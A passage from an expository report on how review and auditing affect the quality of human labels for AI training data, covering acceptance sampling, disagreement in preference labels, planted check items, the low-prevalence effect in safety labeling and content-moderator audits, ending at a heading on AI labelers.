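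The most common faults were statistical. Many papers reported agreement between labelers without explaining what it meant for the data, and samples were often too small to estimate agreement or error rates reliably. For example, a team that checks 50 labels and finds 2 wrong might report an error rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Few papers mentioned training the labelers or running a pilot study.

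Some recent papers describe their review process in much more detail. They still don't show how much a separate reviewer helped.

### A reviewer who creates nothing

*FINCH* (2025) introduces a set of 172 finance and accounting jobs for testing AI agents, such as updating a company's forecast across several spreadsheets. Five experts built it. One reviewed full-time and created no jobs, while the other four created jobs and reviewed part-time. Each job typically had two reviewers, one of whom was always the full-time reviewer.

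About 40% of the jobs, or roughly 69, were revised at least once, and more than 20 went through three or more rounds of checks, so the reviewers were not approving everything. But the 40% isn't an error rate, because a revision could mean anything from correcting a wrong answer to clarifying an instruction. The team also doesn't report how many faults remained.

Even if the team had measured an improvement, the full-time reviewer might not have caused it, because part-time reviewers, group discussions and two AI models that flagged possible problems also contributed to the revisions. The whole process took more than 700 hours of expert work, or about four hours per job, but that total combines creating and reviewing. To learn whether the full-time reviewer was worth having, the team would have had to send some jobs only to part-time reviewers and compare the faults left in those jobs with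 the faults left in the others.

Having one person review everything probably makes the standards more consistent, but it also means a single misunderstanding can affect every job. If reviewing these jobs is like reviewing auditors' work, the full-time reviewer might have found more mistakes if they had also created a few jobs.

### How often does a bad batch pass?

Some labeling projects inspect a sample of each batch of labels to decide whether to accept it, as factories often do with shipments. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with preference labels for *MULTIWORLDBENCH*, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can generate two players' views of the same Minecraft world. Three people judged each of 300 pairs of results, choosing the better one, a tie or "cannot judge". The team inspected a random 20% of each batch of judgments, and if more than 10% of those were wrong, a different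 person relabeled the whole batch.

Suppose a batch has 100 labels, 15 of them wrong, and an inspector checks 20. The batch passes if the inspector finds no more than 2 errors, since 2 out of 20 is exactly 10%. The chance of finding exactly *k* errors is the number of samples that contain *k* wrong labels, divided by the number of all possible samples:

P(*k*) = C(15, *k*) × C(85, 20 − *k*) / C(100, 20)

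C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The formula gives a probability of 2.6% for no errors, 11.9% for one and 23.6% for two, so the bad batch passes 38% of the time.

| Wrong labels in a batch of 100 | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 15 | 38% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 30 | 2% |

A batch can therefore pass a 10% limit on the sample even if more than 10% of its labels are wrong. The limit reliably stops only very bad batches. If a batch with 15 wrong labels passes, at least 13 remain after the inspector corrects every error found.

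The calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes every wrong label. An inspector who recognizes only 60% of them would pass the same batch about 74% of the time. In preference data, the inspector may also count a reasonable minority opinion as an error and reject a good batch. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by asking annotators a specific question about each pair, such as whether a building was still the same one after the players looked away.

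A stricter limit catches more bad batches but rejects more good ones. If the team allowed only one error in 20, a batch with 15 wrong labels would pass about 15% of the time, but a batch with only 5 would fail 26% of the time. Larger samples avoid much of this trade-off. With batches of 1,000 and the original rule, the inspector would check 200 labels, and a batch with 15% wrong would pass only about 2% of the time. However, each failed batch would require 1,000 new labels.

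Relabeling a failed batch may not improve the labels, because the second person may be no more accurate than the first. It would be better to keep both sets, so that every item has two independent labels and an adjudicator can settle the disagreements.

Xu and colleagues don't report the size of their batches, how many failed or how accurate the labels were before and after relabeling. Annotators also completed 30 practice comparisons and discussed their mistakes before they started labeling. Good final labels could come from that training even if no batch failed inspection.

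### What 395 correct records out of 400 can show

*EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest figure for final quality, with 395 of 400 records found correct in a separate final audit. The benchmark contains 8,336 recruitment tasks in Chinese, such as judging whether a candidate fits a job. Before the audit, one expert reviewed every reference answer, a second reviewed unclear or difficult cases, and a third settled disagreements.

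If we treat the audit as a simple random sample, the estimated error rate is 1.25%, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 2.9%, or about 45 to 240 wrong records in the full benchmark. If the auditors caught only 60% of errors and marked no correct records as wrong, the best estimate would rise to 2.1%.

The audit doesn't show how much of this quality came from review. If 5% of the original answers were wrong, the experts removed three-quarters of the errors, but if only 1.25% were wrong, they made no net improvement. The original answers came from sources as varied as recruiters' decisions and AI models' suggestions, so the starting error rate could easily have differed between tasks.

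In the three-stage process, the second expert sees a case only if the first finds it difficult or unclear, so a confident mistake by the first expert doesn't reach the second. The audit figure may not reveal this weakness. The team did have two people independently label another 760 records, and their agreement was high on the tasks with fixed categories, though they could still have made some of the same mistakes.

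### An experiment that would isolate the reviewer

The EHR-Bench auditors could have measured the effect of review with little extra work by judging both the original and the final answers for the same 400 records, without knowing which came first. The FINCH team could have done the same with the first and final versions of its jobs.

That would measure the value of a second look without showing whether a different person needs to do it. A labeler who returns to an item after a break may also notice mistakes, as the fingerprint examiners did when they saw the same prints months later. A fuller experiment would randomly assign items to no review, a second look by the same labeler, visible review by someone else, or blind second labels with an adjudicator. It would record the time each method took and compare the results with answers from outside the group of participants.

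Such an experiment would need about 640 items per group to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5.8%, the benefit of visible review in the earlier example. Distinguishing 5.8% from 4.3%, the rate for two blind labels with moderately correlated mistakes, would take about 3,300. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for every item, which is probably the most expensive part. A project could use fewer items by putting the same ones through several methods, as long as different people handled each method.

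## In preference data, can a reviewer tell an error from a disagreement?

A reviewer who sees only which answer the labeler chose often can't tell an error from a disagreement. Two people commonly disagree on a quarter to a third of preference comparisons, so a reviewer who changes every label they disagree with will mostly change labels that weren't errors. Reviewers can tell the two apart more reliably when the project has written rules or when labelers explain their choices.

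A label is an error if it breaks the project's guidelines, or if the labeler would withdraw it after learning of something they missed, such as a false date. It is a disagreement if the guidelines allow it and the labeler would stand by it.

### How often people agree

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77% of the time. In a dataset that Anthropic released the same year, researchers and labelers agreed on 63% of comparisons, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). The 50 people in Wu's own experiment matched that dataset's labels 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

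Newer figures are similar. People agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 sampled pairs in *TaP* (2025). For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two experts agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 58% of the pairs. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

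People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later, without seeing their first choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The group was small, and some of the changed judgments may only have been switches to "about the same". Still, some of the disagreement between a labeler and a reviewer probably comes from people changing their minds.

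### What 65% or 75% agreement implies

Suppose a reviewer changes every label they would not have chosen. If they agree with the labelers 75% of the time, they will change 2,500 of 10,000 labels. If they agree 65% of the time, they will change 3,500. If 500 labels are real errors and the reviewer catches all of them, only 20% of the changes are corrections in the first case and 14% in the second. The other 2,000 or 3,000 changes spoil legitimate labels, so the review is far below the break-even point.

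The agreement rate doesn't show how many disagreements are errors. In Cai and Li's model, labelers agree 65% of the time if they are fully attentive and users split about 77 to 23 on every pair. They also agree 65% of the time if every pair has a clear winner and each labeler carelessly picks the loser 23% of the time. A reviewer could help a lot in the second case but do a lot of harm in the first.

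Estimates of "noise" in preference data may include both errors and disagreements. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports estimates for public datasets that range from slight to nearly 50%. A dataset with half its labels wrong at random would contain no information about which answers people prefer, so the highest estimates probably count some disagreements as errors.

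### How a reviewer's taste replaces the users'

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of correct answers, each pair has one brief answer and one detailed one. The guidelines don't mention length. The reviewer always prefers the detailed answer, but only 70% of users do.

1. Careful labelers choose the detailed answer 700 times and the brief one 300 times. The reviewer "corrects" all 300.
2. The labelers notice the corrections, or lose a bonus because of them, and begin to choose what the reviewer likes. On the next 1,000 pairs, they choose the detailed answer 900 times.
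3. The reviewer now changes 10% of labels instead of 30%, and agreement between labelers rises from 58% to 82%. The project manager concludes that quality has improved.
4. The final labels all favor the detailed answer, and even the original labels now greatly understate how many users like brief ones.

With the penalty from the Berlin Wall example, a reward model trained on the honest labels, 70% of which favor the detailed answer, would score that answer about 0.85 points higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If 90% of labels favored it, the gap would be 2.2 points. If all of them did, nothing in the data would limit the gap, and the developer could end up training the language model to be much wordier than users want. A reviewer who always preferred brief answers would be even worse, because the reward model would learn the opposite of what most users think.

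The evidence that people adapt to a reviewer's taste comes from auditing, where staff tailor workpapers to their superiors. How quickly preference labelers would do the same is unknown, but they have good reason to. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give the chance that a labeler and an expert agree:

agreement = 1/2 + 2η(*p* − 1/2)(*e* − 1/2)

Here *p* is the share of users who prefer an answer, *e* is the chance that the expert prefers it, and η is the labeler's attentiveness. In the example, *p* = 0.7 for the detailed answer, and *e* is 1 for a reviewer who always prefers detail and 0 for one who always prefers brevity. The last row of the table adds a labeler who copies the reviewer's taste.

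| Labeler | Agreement with a reviewer who likes detail | Agreement with a reviewer who likes brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive and honest | 70% | 30% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Copies the reviewer's taste | 100% | 100% |

If an owner paid for agreement, copying would earn the most. If the reviewer had a minority taste, random clicking would also earn more than honest work.

### Some labels are plainly wrong

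Reviewers can still catch many errors without imposing their taste. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a public dataset labeled by an AI model. The prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The winning answer began with the right number, 13, but then added a long series of other problems and solutions, many of them wrong. A reviewer can see that this breaks the instruction, whatever style they like.

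Mistakes can also enter after someone has judged the answers. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the winning answer in nearly half the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset was released. Auditing even a small sample could have caught it.

A project can therefore let reviewers change a label only if they cite a false statement, a missed instruction or a specific guideline. Otherwise, the project keeps the original label and records the reviewer's choice as a second opinion. Suppose this rule lowers the detection rate to 50% but cuts false corrections to 1% of correct labels. In the project with 500 errors, the reviewer would fix 250 labels and wrongly change 95 correct ones.

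*VariErr NLI* (2024) lets labelers help decide what counts as an error. The task was to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Labelers gave a reason for each label, and in a later round they judged whether their own and their colleagues' reasons made sense. In one example, a "contradiction" label counted as an error because the person who gave it no longer accepted their own reason, even though colleagues did. The first round took each labeler about 26 hours for 500 items, and the second added about 15. The researchers haven't shown that this method works as well for preferences.

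### Auditing reasons instead of choices

Labelers for Community Alignment, the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, were told to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value. Auditors rated the labelers' written reasons as high, medium or low quality rather than marking unusual choices as wrong, which would have contradicted those instructions.

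In the project's training phase, each labeler completed ten tasks. Some were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for a school science essay, while the other answers were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Labelers who failed two of these tests had to leave. Labelers worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the main phase only if it passed at least 85% of its attention tests and at least 85% of its labelers' reasons were of medium or high quality.

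In the main phase, labelers had to explain only 28% of their choices. The 350-plus removals mentioned earlier, about a tenth of the 3,603 participants, resulted from all the quality checks, not just the audits of reasons. The researchers don't report how many people were removed for giving poor reasons, or whether the labels improved as a result.

To audit a choice, a reviewer asks whether they would have picked the same answer. If the labeler gives a reason, the reviewer can instead check whether it describes the answers and whether a sensible person could choose on that basis. For example, a labeler might write, "I chose the brief one because the other repeats itself." A reviewer who likes detail can confirm the repetition and accept the choice. If the labeler writes, "I chose B because it has the right date," the reviewer can look up the date and catch the error if it is wrong. A reason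 like "B is better and more informative" would fit almost any pair, so it is little evidence that the labeler read either answer.

The vendor's auditors checked labelers' reasons in English, so labelers in Brazil, France, India and Italy had to write them in English to take part. The researchers warn that the data may not represent people who don't speak English.

A good reason doesn't prove that the labeler preferred the answer, either. In Wu's experiment, participants chose between two AI answers and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Their reasons for these answers were about as long as their genuine reasons and took about as long to write. One participant praised a swapped answer for "specific and accurate information", although it called Lucifer a planet.

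Participants couldn't see the two answers together when they wrote their reasons, which probably made the swaps harder to notice. A project can keep both answers on the screen. The result also suggests that labelers may sincerely defend a reviewer's change if the project presents it to them as their own choice, so their approval is weak evidence that the change was right.

### How many checks does it take to judge a labeler?

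An owner can also try to judge how careful each labeler is. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a company (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) whose effort it can't observe. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a labeler decides how attentive to be (η) by weighing the extra pay against the extra effort. The company can base pay only on the items it checks.

Identifying inattentive labelers by comparing their choices with an expert's takes many checks, because on close calls an attentive labeler's choices look much like random clicking. Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of four public datasets, reasonable accuracy requires 100 to 500 checks, even if the expert knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer.

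Without that knowledge, a reviewer can need far more checks. Suppose an attentive labeler agrees with the expert 71% of the time, the rate at which two experts agreed with each other on the research reports. A labeler who guesses on a fifth of the items would agree 67% of the time. The reviewer would need about 1,250 checks to tell the two labelers apart with a 5% risk of misjudging either one.

Liu and colleagues propose giving labelers some of their own items again and measuring how often they make the same choice. This avoids penalizing labelers for unusual tastes. In one calculation, they assume that an attentive labeler repeats 99% of choices. A labeler who guesses on a fifth of the items would then repeat 89%, and about 50 repeated items would be enough to tell the two apart.

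That assumption may be much too optimistic. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices. If they were fully attentive, the same comparison would be between 68% and 64% and would require about 1,900 repeated items. Even at the 74% rate for strong preferences, it would require nearly 1,000. A labeler can also easily fake consistency by always picking the longer answer.

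Liu and colleagues also use the model to compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, such as repeating 90% of choices, with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. As the number of checks *n* grows, the company's loss from not observing effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with the fixed bonus and 1/*n* with steadily rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by about 56% with the bonus and 75% with rising pay. The bonus does worse because labelers can reduce their effort until they are only just safe from missing the threshold. These are mathematical results, and the payment rules were not tested on labelers.

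### What makes a good planted item?

Planted items mostly avoid the problem of taste if nearly everyone agrees on their answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good planted item needs a nearly certain answer and should look like the ordinary items. If opinion is split 50–50, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the labeler made an effort, and if planted items are easy to recognize, labelers can be careful only on those.

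They suggest finding candidates with a reward model. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with more than 90% of the existing labels on the 10% of pairs it was most confident about. Human experts can then remove unsuitable pairs, which matters because a reward model that has learned to favor long answers may confidently pick pairs that penalize people who prefer short answers.

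The researchers tested two kinds of planted item on 90 online workers. Each worker saw nine pairs of answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were planted, and workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the workers, the planted pairs looked like the other seven. For the rest, the same two pairs included an instruction such as "please select Response 2".

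| Planted items | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed both | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Obvious | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Workers who passed did better on the other pairs, so planted items provide useful information about a labeler. The advantage of disguising them is less certain, because the accuracy gap was 11 points with disguised items and 7 with obvious ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 45 workers in each group. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because every worker could earn it.

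Two planted items are too few for real use, since someone who clicks at random has a 25% chance of passing both. With ten items and one mistake allowed, the chance is about 1%. The researchers recommend between a few tens and about a hundred planted items.

### Removing careless users

Cai and Li identify careless chatbot users by how often they choose a stronger model's answer over a weaker one's. They tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Keeping the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, filtering gave no improvement, because the method could not tell careful users from careless ones.

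The simulation can't measure how often the method mistakes unusual tastes for carelessness, because a single reward model made every attentive choice. Removing real users with unusual tastes would distort the data much as the reviewer did in the example above.

### What is a caught error worth?

In an early study from 2024, Gao, Alon and Metzler reported that raising the error rate in preference data by 10 percentage points could lower a trained model's win rate by as much as 30 points.

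In newer tests, reward models could still rank answers well when many labels were wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's score on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't show all the damage from wrong labels. If 90% of people prefer answer A and a random 10% of labels are swapped, 82% of labels will still favor A. The reward model still ranks A first, but the ideal gap between the scores falls from 2.2 to 1.5 points. In Wu's experiment, the average gap halved with 16% wrong labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, but the reward model's scores for them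 kept rising as the number of answers grew, so an owner can't rely on those scores to reveal bad labels.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the reward models learned almost nothing, but swapping those on the clearest 30% did much less damage. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested errors that consistently favored shorter answers. Once these affected 20% of labels, a training method designed to tolerate errors did worse than the standard method it was meant to improve on. A reviewer who imposes a taste for short answers would introduce such errors, mostly on close pairs.

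For random errors, buying more labels may be cheaper than reviewing the existing ones. On close comparisons, a label with error rate *r* carries about (1 − 2*r*)² as much information as a perfect one, which is 64% at a 10% error rate and 78% at 5.8%. Reviewing all 10,000 labels in the earlier example therefore adds about as much information as 2,200 more unreviewed labels, or about 4,400 if 90% of users prefer the same answer in each pair. If checking a label takes half as long as making one, the review costs as much as 5,000 new labels. More labels won't help if the labelers all misread a guideline in the same way, but a reviewer who notices that mistake can correct it throughout the dataset.

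## Does review catch the errors that matter in safety labeling?

Review probably catches fewer of the errors that matter in safety labeling than its overall detection rate suggests. The worst error is usually marking something dangerous as safe, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Most of the evidence for this comes from people searching images for tumors, weapons or letters, so the size of the effect for written requests is uncertain.

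A reviewer of safety labels can consult a written policy, which a reviewer of preferences often can't. But if few requests break the policy, a reviewer can be right nearly all the time and still miss most of the dangerous ones. The two possible errors also differ in severity, since a needless refusal annoys a user, while a missed danger may help someone cause serious harm.

### Which labels should a second person see?

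In a hypothetical project, a labeler judges 10,000 requests, of which 500 break the policy. The labeler wrongly marks 200 of these as safe and 285 harmless requests as unsafe. The project owner could send either the "safe" labels or the "unsafe" labels to a reviewer, who corrects 60% of wrong labels but changes 2% of correct labels to wrong ones. Each check costs 10 cents.

| | Review only "safe" labels | Review only "unsafe" labels |
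|---|---|---|
| Labels to check | 9,415 | 585 |
| Errors fixed | 120 missed dangers | 171 needless refusals |
| Errors added | 184 needless refusals | 6 missed dangers |
| Cost of checking | $942 | $59 |

Suppose a needless refusal costs $1. Reviewing the "safe" labels saves money if a missed danger costs more than about $9, since (184 + 942) / 120 = 9.4. Reviewing the "unsafe" labels saves money if a missed danger costs less than about $19, since (171 − 59) / 6 = 18.7. The owner should therefore review only the "unsafe" labels if a missed danger costs less than about $9, only the "safe" labels if it costs more than about $19, and both if the cost is in between.

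For instructions that could get someone killed, the cost is far above $19, so the owner should review the "safe" labels even though about 98% of them are right. Reviewing the "unsafe" labels could do harm, because the 6 dangerous requests the reviewer releases would outweigh the 171 harmless ones. Requiring two people to agree before a label changes from "unsafe" to "safe" would reduce that risk.

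These thresholds are rough because they count each wrong label as one wrong decision by the finished classifier. They also assume that a reviewer catches 60% of errors when only 2% of labels are wrong.

### People miss what they rarely see

Psychologists call this problem the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, describe the 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that first measured it. People searched images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

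Experts are susceptible too. When researchers slipped mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's normal screening, at a rate of about 1%, radiologists missed 30% of them.

If the reviewer caught only 40% of the dangers in the "safe" pile instead of 60% because they are rare, the reviewer would miss 120 dangers instead of 80. A missed danger would then have to cost about $13 for the review to be worth its cost, even if the reviewer also made half as many false corrections.

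Individual kinds of danger can be much rarer than 2%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a safety dataset from Peking University, divides harm into 19 categories. If the 2% of missed dangers were spread evenly over that many categories, each would make up about 0.1% of the pile.

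*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not measurably change. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, although publication bias may have inflated it. It was larger in studies where people learned after every item whether they were right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that no target was there.

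People can also drift in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe "prevalence-induced concept change", in which people who get no feedback widen a category as its members become rare, so that when unethical requests become rare, innocuous ones start to look unethical. Applying a safety policy is often closer to this kind of judgment than to looking for a gun in a suitcase. A project should therefore measure both missed dangers and false alarms before deciding which way its reviewers lean.

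### Do two searchers miss fewer rare targets?

Early evidence on paired searchers was discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which both searchers tended to miss the same targets.

Kunar and colleagues got a much better result. Students checked 1,000 mammograms, 20 of which showed a cancerous mass, and could correct accidental responses. Students working alone missed about 7% of the masses. Pairs who sat together and agreed on each answer missed 2.5%. When the students in each pair worked in separate rooms, and a mass counted as found if either reported it, the 12 pairs missed none.

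The perfect score is not very surprising. If students who each miss 6.5% of masses make independent mistakes, both will miss 0.4%, or about one of the 240 chances these pairs had. The masses were also easy to recognize once someone looked at them. In a second experiment with more varied masses, individuals missed 17% of the rare cancers and separate pairs missed between 4% and 8%. Independent mistakes would have produced about 3%, so partners tended to miss some of the same cancers, but pairs still missed far fewer than individuals did.

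How a project combines judgments matters as much as how many people make them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes missed even more as the number of voters grew.

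If three people each miss 51% of dangers independently, a majority vote misses about 52%. If an adjudicator instead checked every item that at least one of them flagged, only 13% of dangers would go unchecked. The adjudicator would have to dismiss more false alarms, but that is worthwhile when missing a danger is much worse than doing an extra check.

### Planting dangers in the queue

Planted items can make dangers seem less rare. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people labeled blood cells on a medical crowdsourcing platform. One-fifth of the unlabeled cells were cancerous. A third of the images people saw were planted, and they received feedback only on those. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the planted images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

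Asking for probabilities helped as well. With yes-or-no labels and 20% cancerous cells among the planted images, the combined judgment of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. An AI model trained on those labels missed 24%. The researchers also had people estimate the chance that each cell was cancerous, and used the planted images to correct the estimates:

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *α* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*

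Here *p* is the original probability and *q* the corrected one. The planted images show how cautious people are, which determines *α* and *β*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, for example, an estimate of 30% becomes 76%. After the researchers corrected each person's estimates and then the group's average, the group missed about 9% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the others. A safety project could similarly ask reviewers how likely a request is to break the policy, if it has enough planted items to fit the correction.

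Planted items may help only with dangers that resemble them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary displays helped them find more of the real Ts. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Planting hate speech in a review queue may therefore do little to help reviewers spot weapons instructions.

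Making errors seem more common also takes many planted items. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 labels, 20 of them wrong. Raising the apparent error rate to 10% takes about 89 planted errors, but raising it to 50% takes 960, which nearly doubles the number of labels to review.

For that much extra work, an owner could hire a second reviewer instead. Chen and Howe compared these options in two small experiments with the same workload. Single searchers who saw planted targets found more real targets than pairs did, but also raised more false alarms. The experiments gave no convincing evidence that either method made people better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In the first experiment, searchers who saw planted targets spent an average of 23 seconds before reporting that a target was absent, while pairs spent 14. If missing a danger would be very harmful, the extra caution may be worth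 the false alarms.

### What safety datasets report

Several safety datasets went through more than one stage of review. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset from Peking University, a vendor's quality team reviewed every labeled question-answer pair, and the researchers then checked the batch again. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a similar process.

Successive rounds of review can't fix an unclear policy. The BeaverTails team had to throw out a large portion of its preference rankings because people disagreed about harmlessness, including whether an incorrect answer is less harmless and how an AI should discuss gun control. After the team changed its approach, agreement in its quality tests rose by about 15%.

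Reviewers can also correctly confirm which of two answers is safer without checking whether either one is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the AI model GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, and it judged 82% of the winning answers unsafe. A winning answer only has to be the safer of the two, so the label can be correct even if both answers are unsafe. A developer who treats every winner as a good example would still teach a model to give unsafe answers.

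GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes too, so the 82% isn't exact. But some labels favored the less safe answer. When a user asked how to conceal a license plate to take gas without paying, the answer labeled safer suggested putting the plate in the trunk, while the other offered no help. Reviewers should therefore check both which answer is safer and whether that answer is safe at all. PKU-SafeRLHF includes a separate safety judgment for each answer, which developers can use to filter the pairs.

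Twelve people labeled the data for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters. Each item received at least three labels, and a majority vote decided whether it was safe. The labelers agreed about 74% of the time. The team divided the data into batches of 1,000 to 3,000 items and audited 10% to 15% of each batch.

An audit of that size can provide little information about rare errors. In a batch of 2,000 items, it might cover 250. If 2% of the items were unsafe but labeled safe, the sample would contain about five of them, and an auditor who caught 60% would find three. An owner could find more by also auditing every item that the majority called safe but one labeler called unsafe.

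A low average error rate is not enough reassurance for safety data, because research has found that even a small share of deliberately bad labels can affect a model's behavior.

### Auditing content moderators

Social media companies have run a similar system on a much larger scale. Facebook said in *Hard Questions* (2018) that it audited a sample of moderators' decisions every week and regularly audited the auditors.

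According to Input's *Report Facebook moderators are being held to unrealistic standards of quality*, moderators could make only four or five mistakes a month, a 2% failure rate. Moderators with above-average scores audited their colleagues and could deduct points from their scores. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that a moderation site in Tampa regularly missed Facebook's 98% accuracy target.

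With a 2% allowance, whether a moderator stays within the limit depends heavily on chance. If the limit of five mistakes a month is a 2% failure rate, auditors check about 250 decisions a month. A moderator who is actually right 98% of the time would exceed the limit in about 38% of months, while one who is right 97% of the time would stay within it in about 24%. If auditors wrongly mark 2% of correct decisions as mistakes, even a perfect moderator would average five recorded mistakes a month.

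An accuracy target can also hide the errors that matter most. If 2% of posts break the rules, a moderator who approves everything is 98% accurate. Reported posts probably break the rules more often, so approving all of them would be less accurate. A safety project should still score missed dangers separately from needless refusals.

Because auditors make mistakes, the people they audit need a way to appeal. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that disputes with quality-control reviewers took up moderators' time and contributed to a "rancorous atmosphere." Newton (2019) reported in *The Trauma Floor* that moderators at a Facebook contractor's site in Arizona pressed auditors to reverse their rulings. One auditor began bringing a gun to work after colleagues made threats in the parking lot.

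Intimidation can corrupt an audit as much as the bribes and favors discussed earlier. A labeling project can protect its auditors by hiding their names and having someone else decide appeals. It should also recheck decisions that nobody appealed, because moderators have no reason to complain when an auditor overlooks their mistakes. Without these rechecks, auditors would know that only their criticisms could be challenged, and it would be easiest for them to approve everything.

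### When a second generalist isn't enough

People's backgrounds can affect what they consider unsafe. To study this, the *DICES Dataset* (2023) collected more than 2.5 million safety ratings from large, diverse groups of people on 1,340 conversations. It says more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from mistakes and badly designed tasks.

A majority vote can override the view of the people most affected. Suppose a message seems threatening to 80% of a group that makes up a tenth of users, but to only 20% of everyone else. If three labelers were drawn at random from all users, a majority would call the message safe about 83% of the time. That label may be right if the policy is based on how a typical user would understand the message, but if it is based on how the targeted group would understand it, the project needs labelers from that group.

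Sometimes labelers lack the knowledge to recognize a danger. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which examines moderation in languages with few digital resources, found that companies often fail to send posts to moderators who know the language, partly because their language-detection software is poor. A second moderator who doesn't know a local slur will miss it as the first one did.

A specialist can be worth a much higher price in such cases. Suppose a generalist recognizes 40 of 100 dangerous chemistry requests. A second generalist with similar training might find 10 of the 60 that the first missed, while a chemist who recognizes 90% of them would find 54. Even at five times the price, the chemist would find slightly more dangerous requests per dollar.

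Labelers often don't know what they have missed, so a project can't rely only on them to ask for help. It can plant dangerous items from each category and send a whole category to specialists if generalists do badly on it. It can also explain the fact the labelers missed, such as what a slur means, and ask them to judge the item again. If they stand by their label, the dispute is probably about the policy, and a specialist's technical knowledge won't settle it.

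### A law that requires two people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies the four-eyes principle to AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

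The requirement does not apply yet. Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain* describes a proposed amendment that would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as biometric identification from August 2026 to December 2027. That delay is now law, and the EU published the final amendment on July 24, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

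Requiring two people to confirm a match helps protect against false matches, though less well if both make the same mistakes. It does nothing about matches that the system misses. The Act requires separate verification but doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's conclusion, as the examiners who confirmed the Mayfield match did.

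## What changes when an AI does the labeling or the reviewing?

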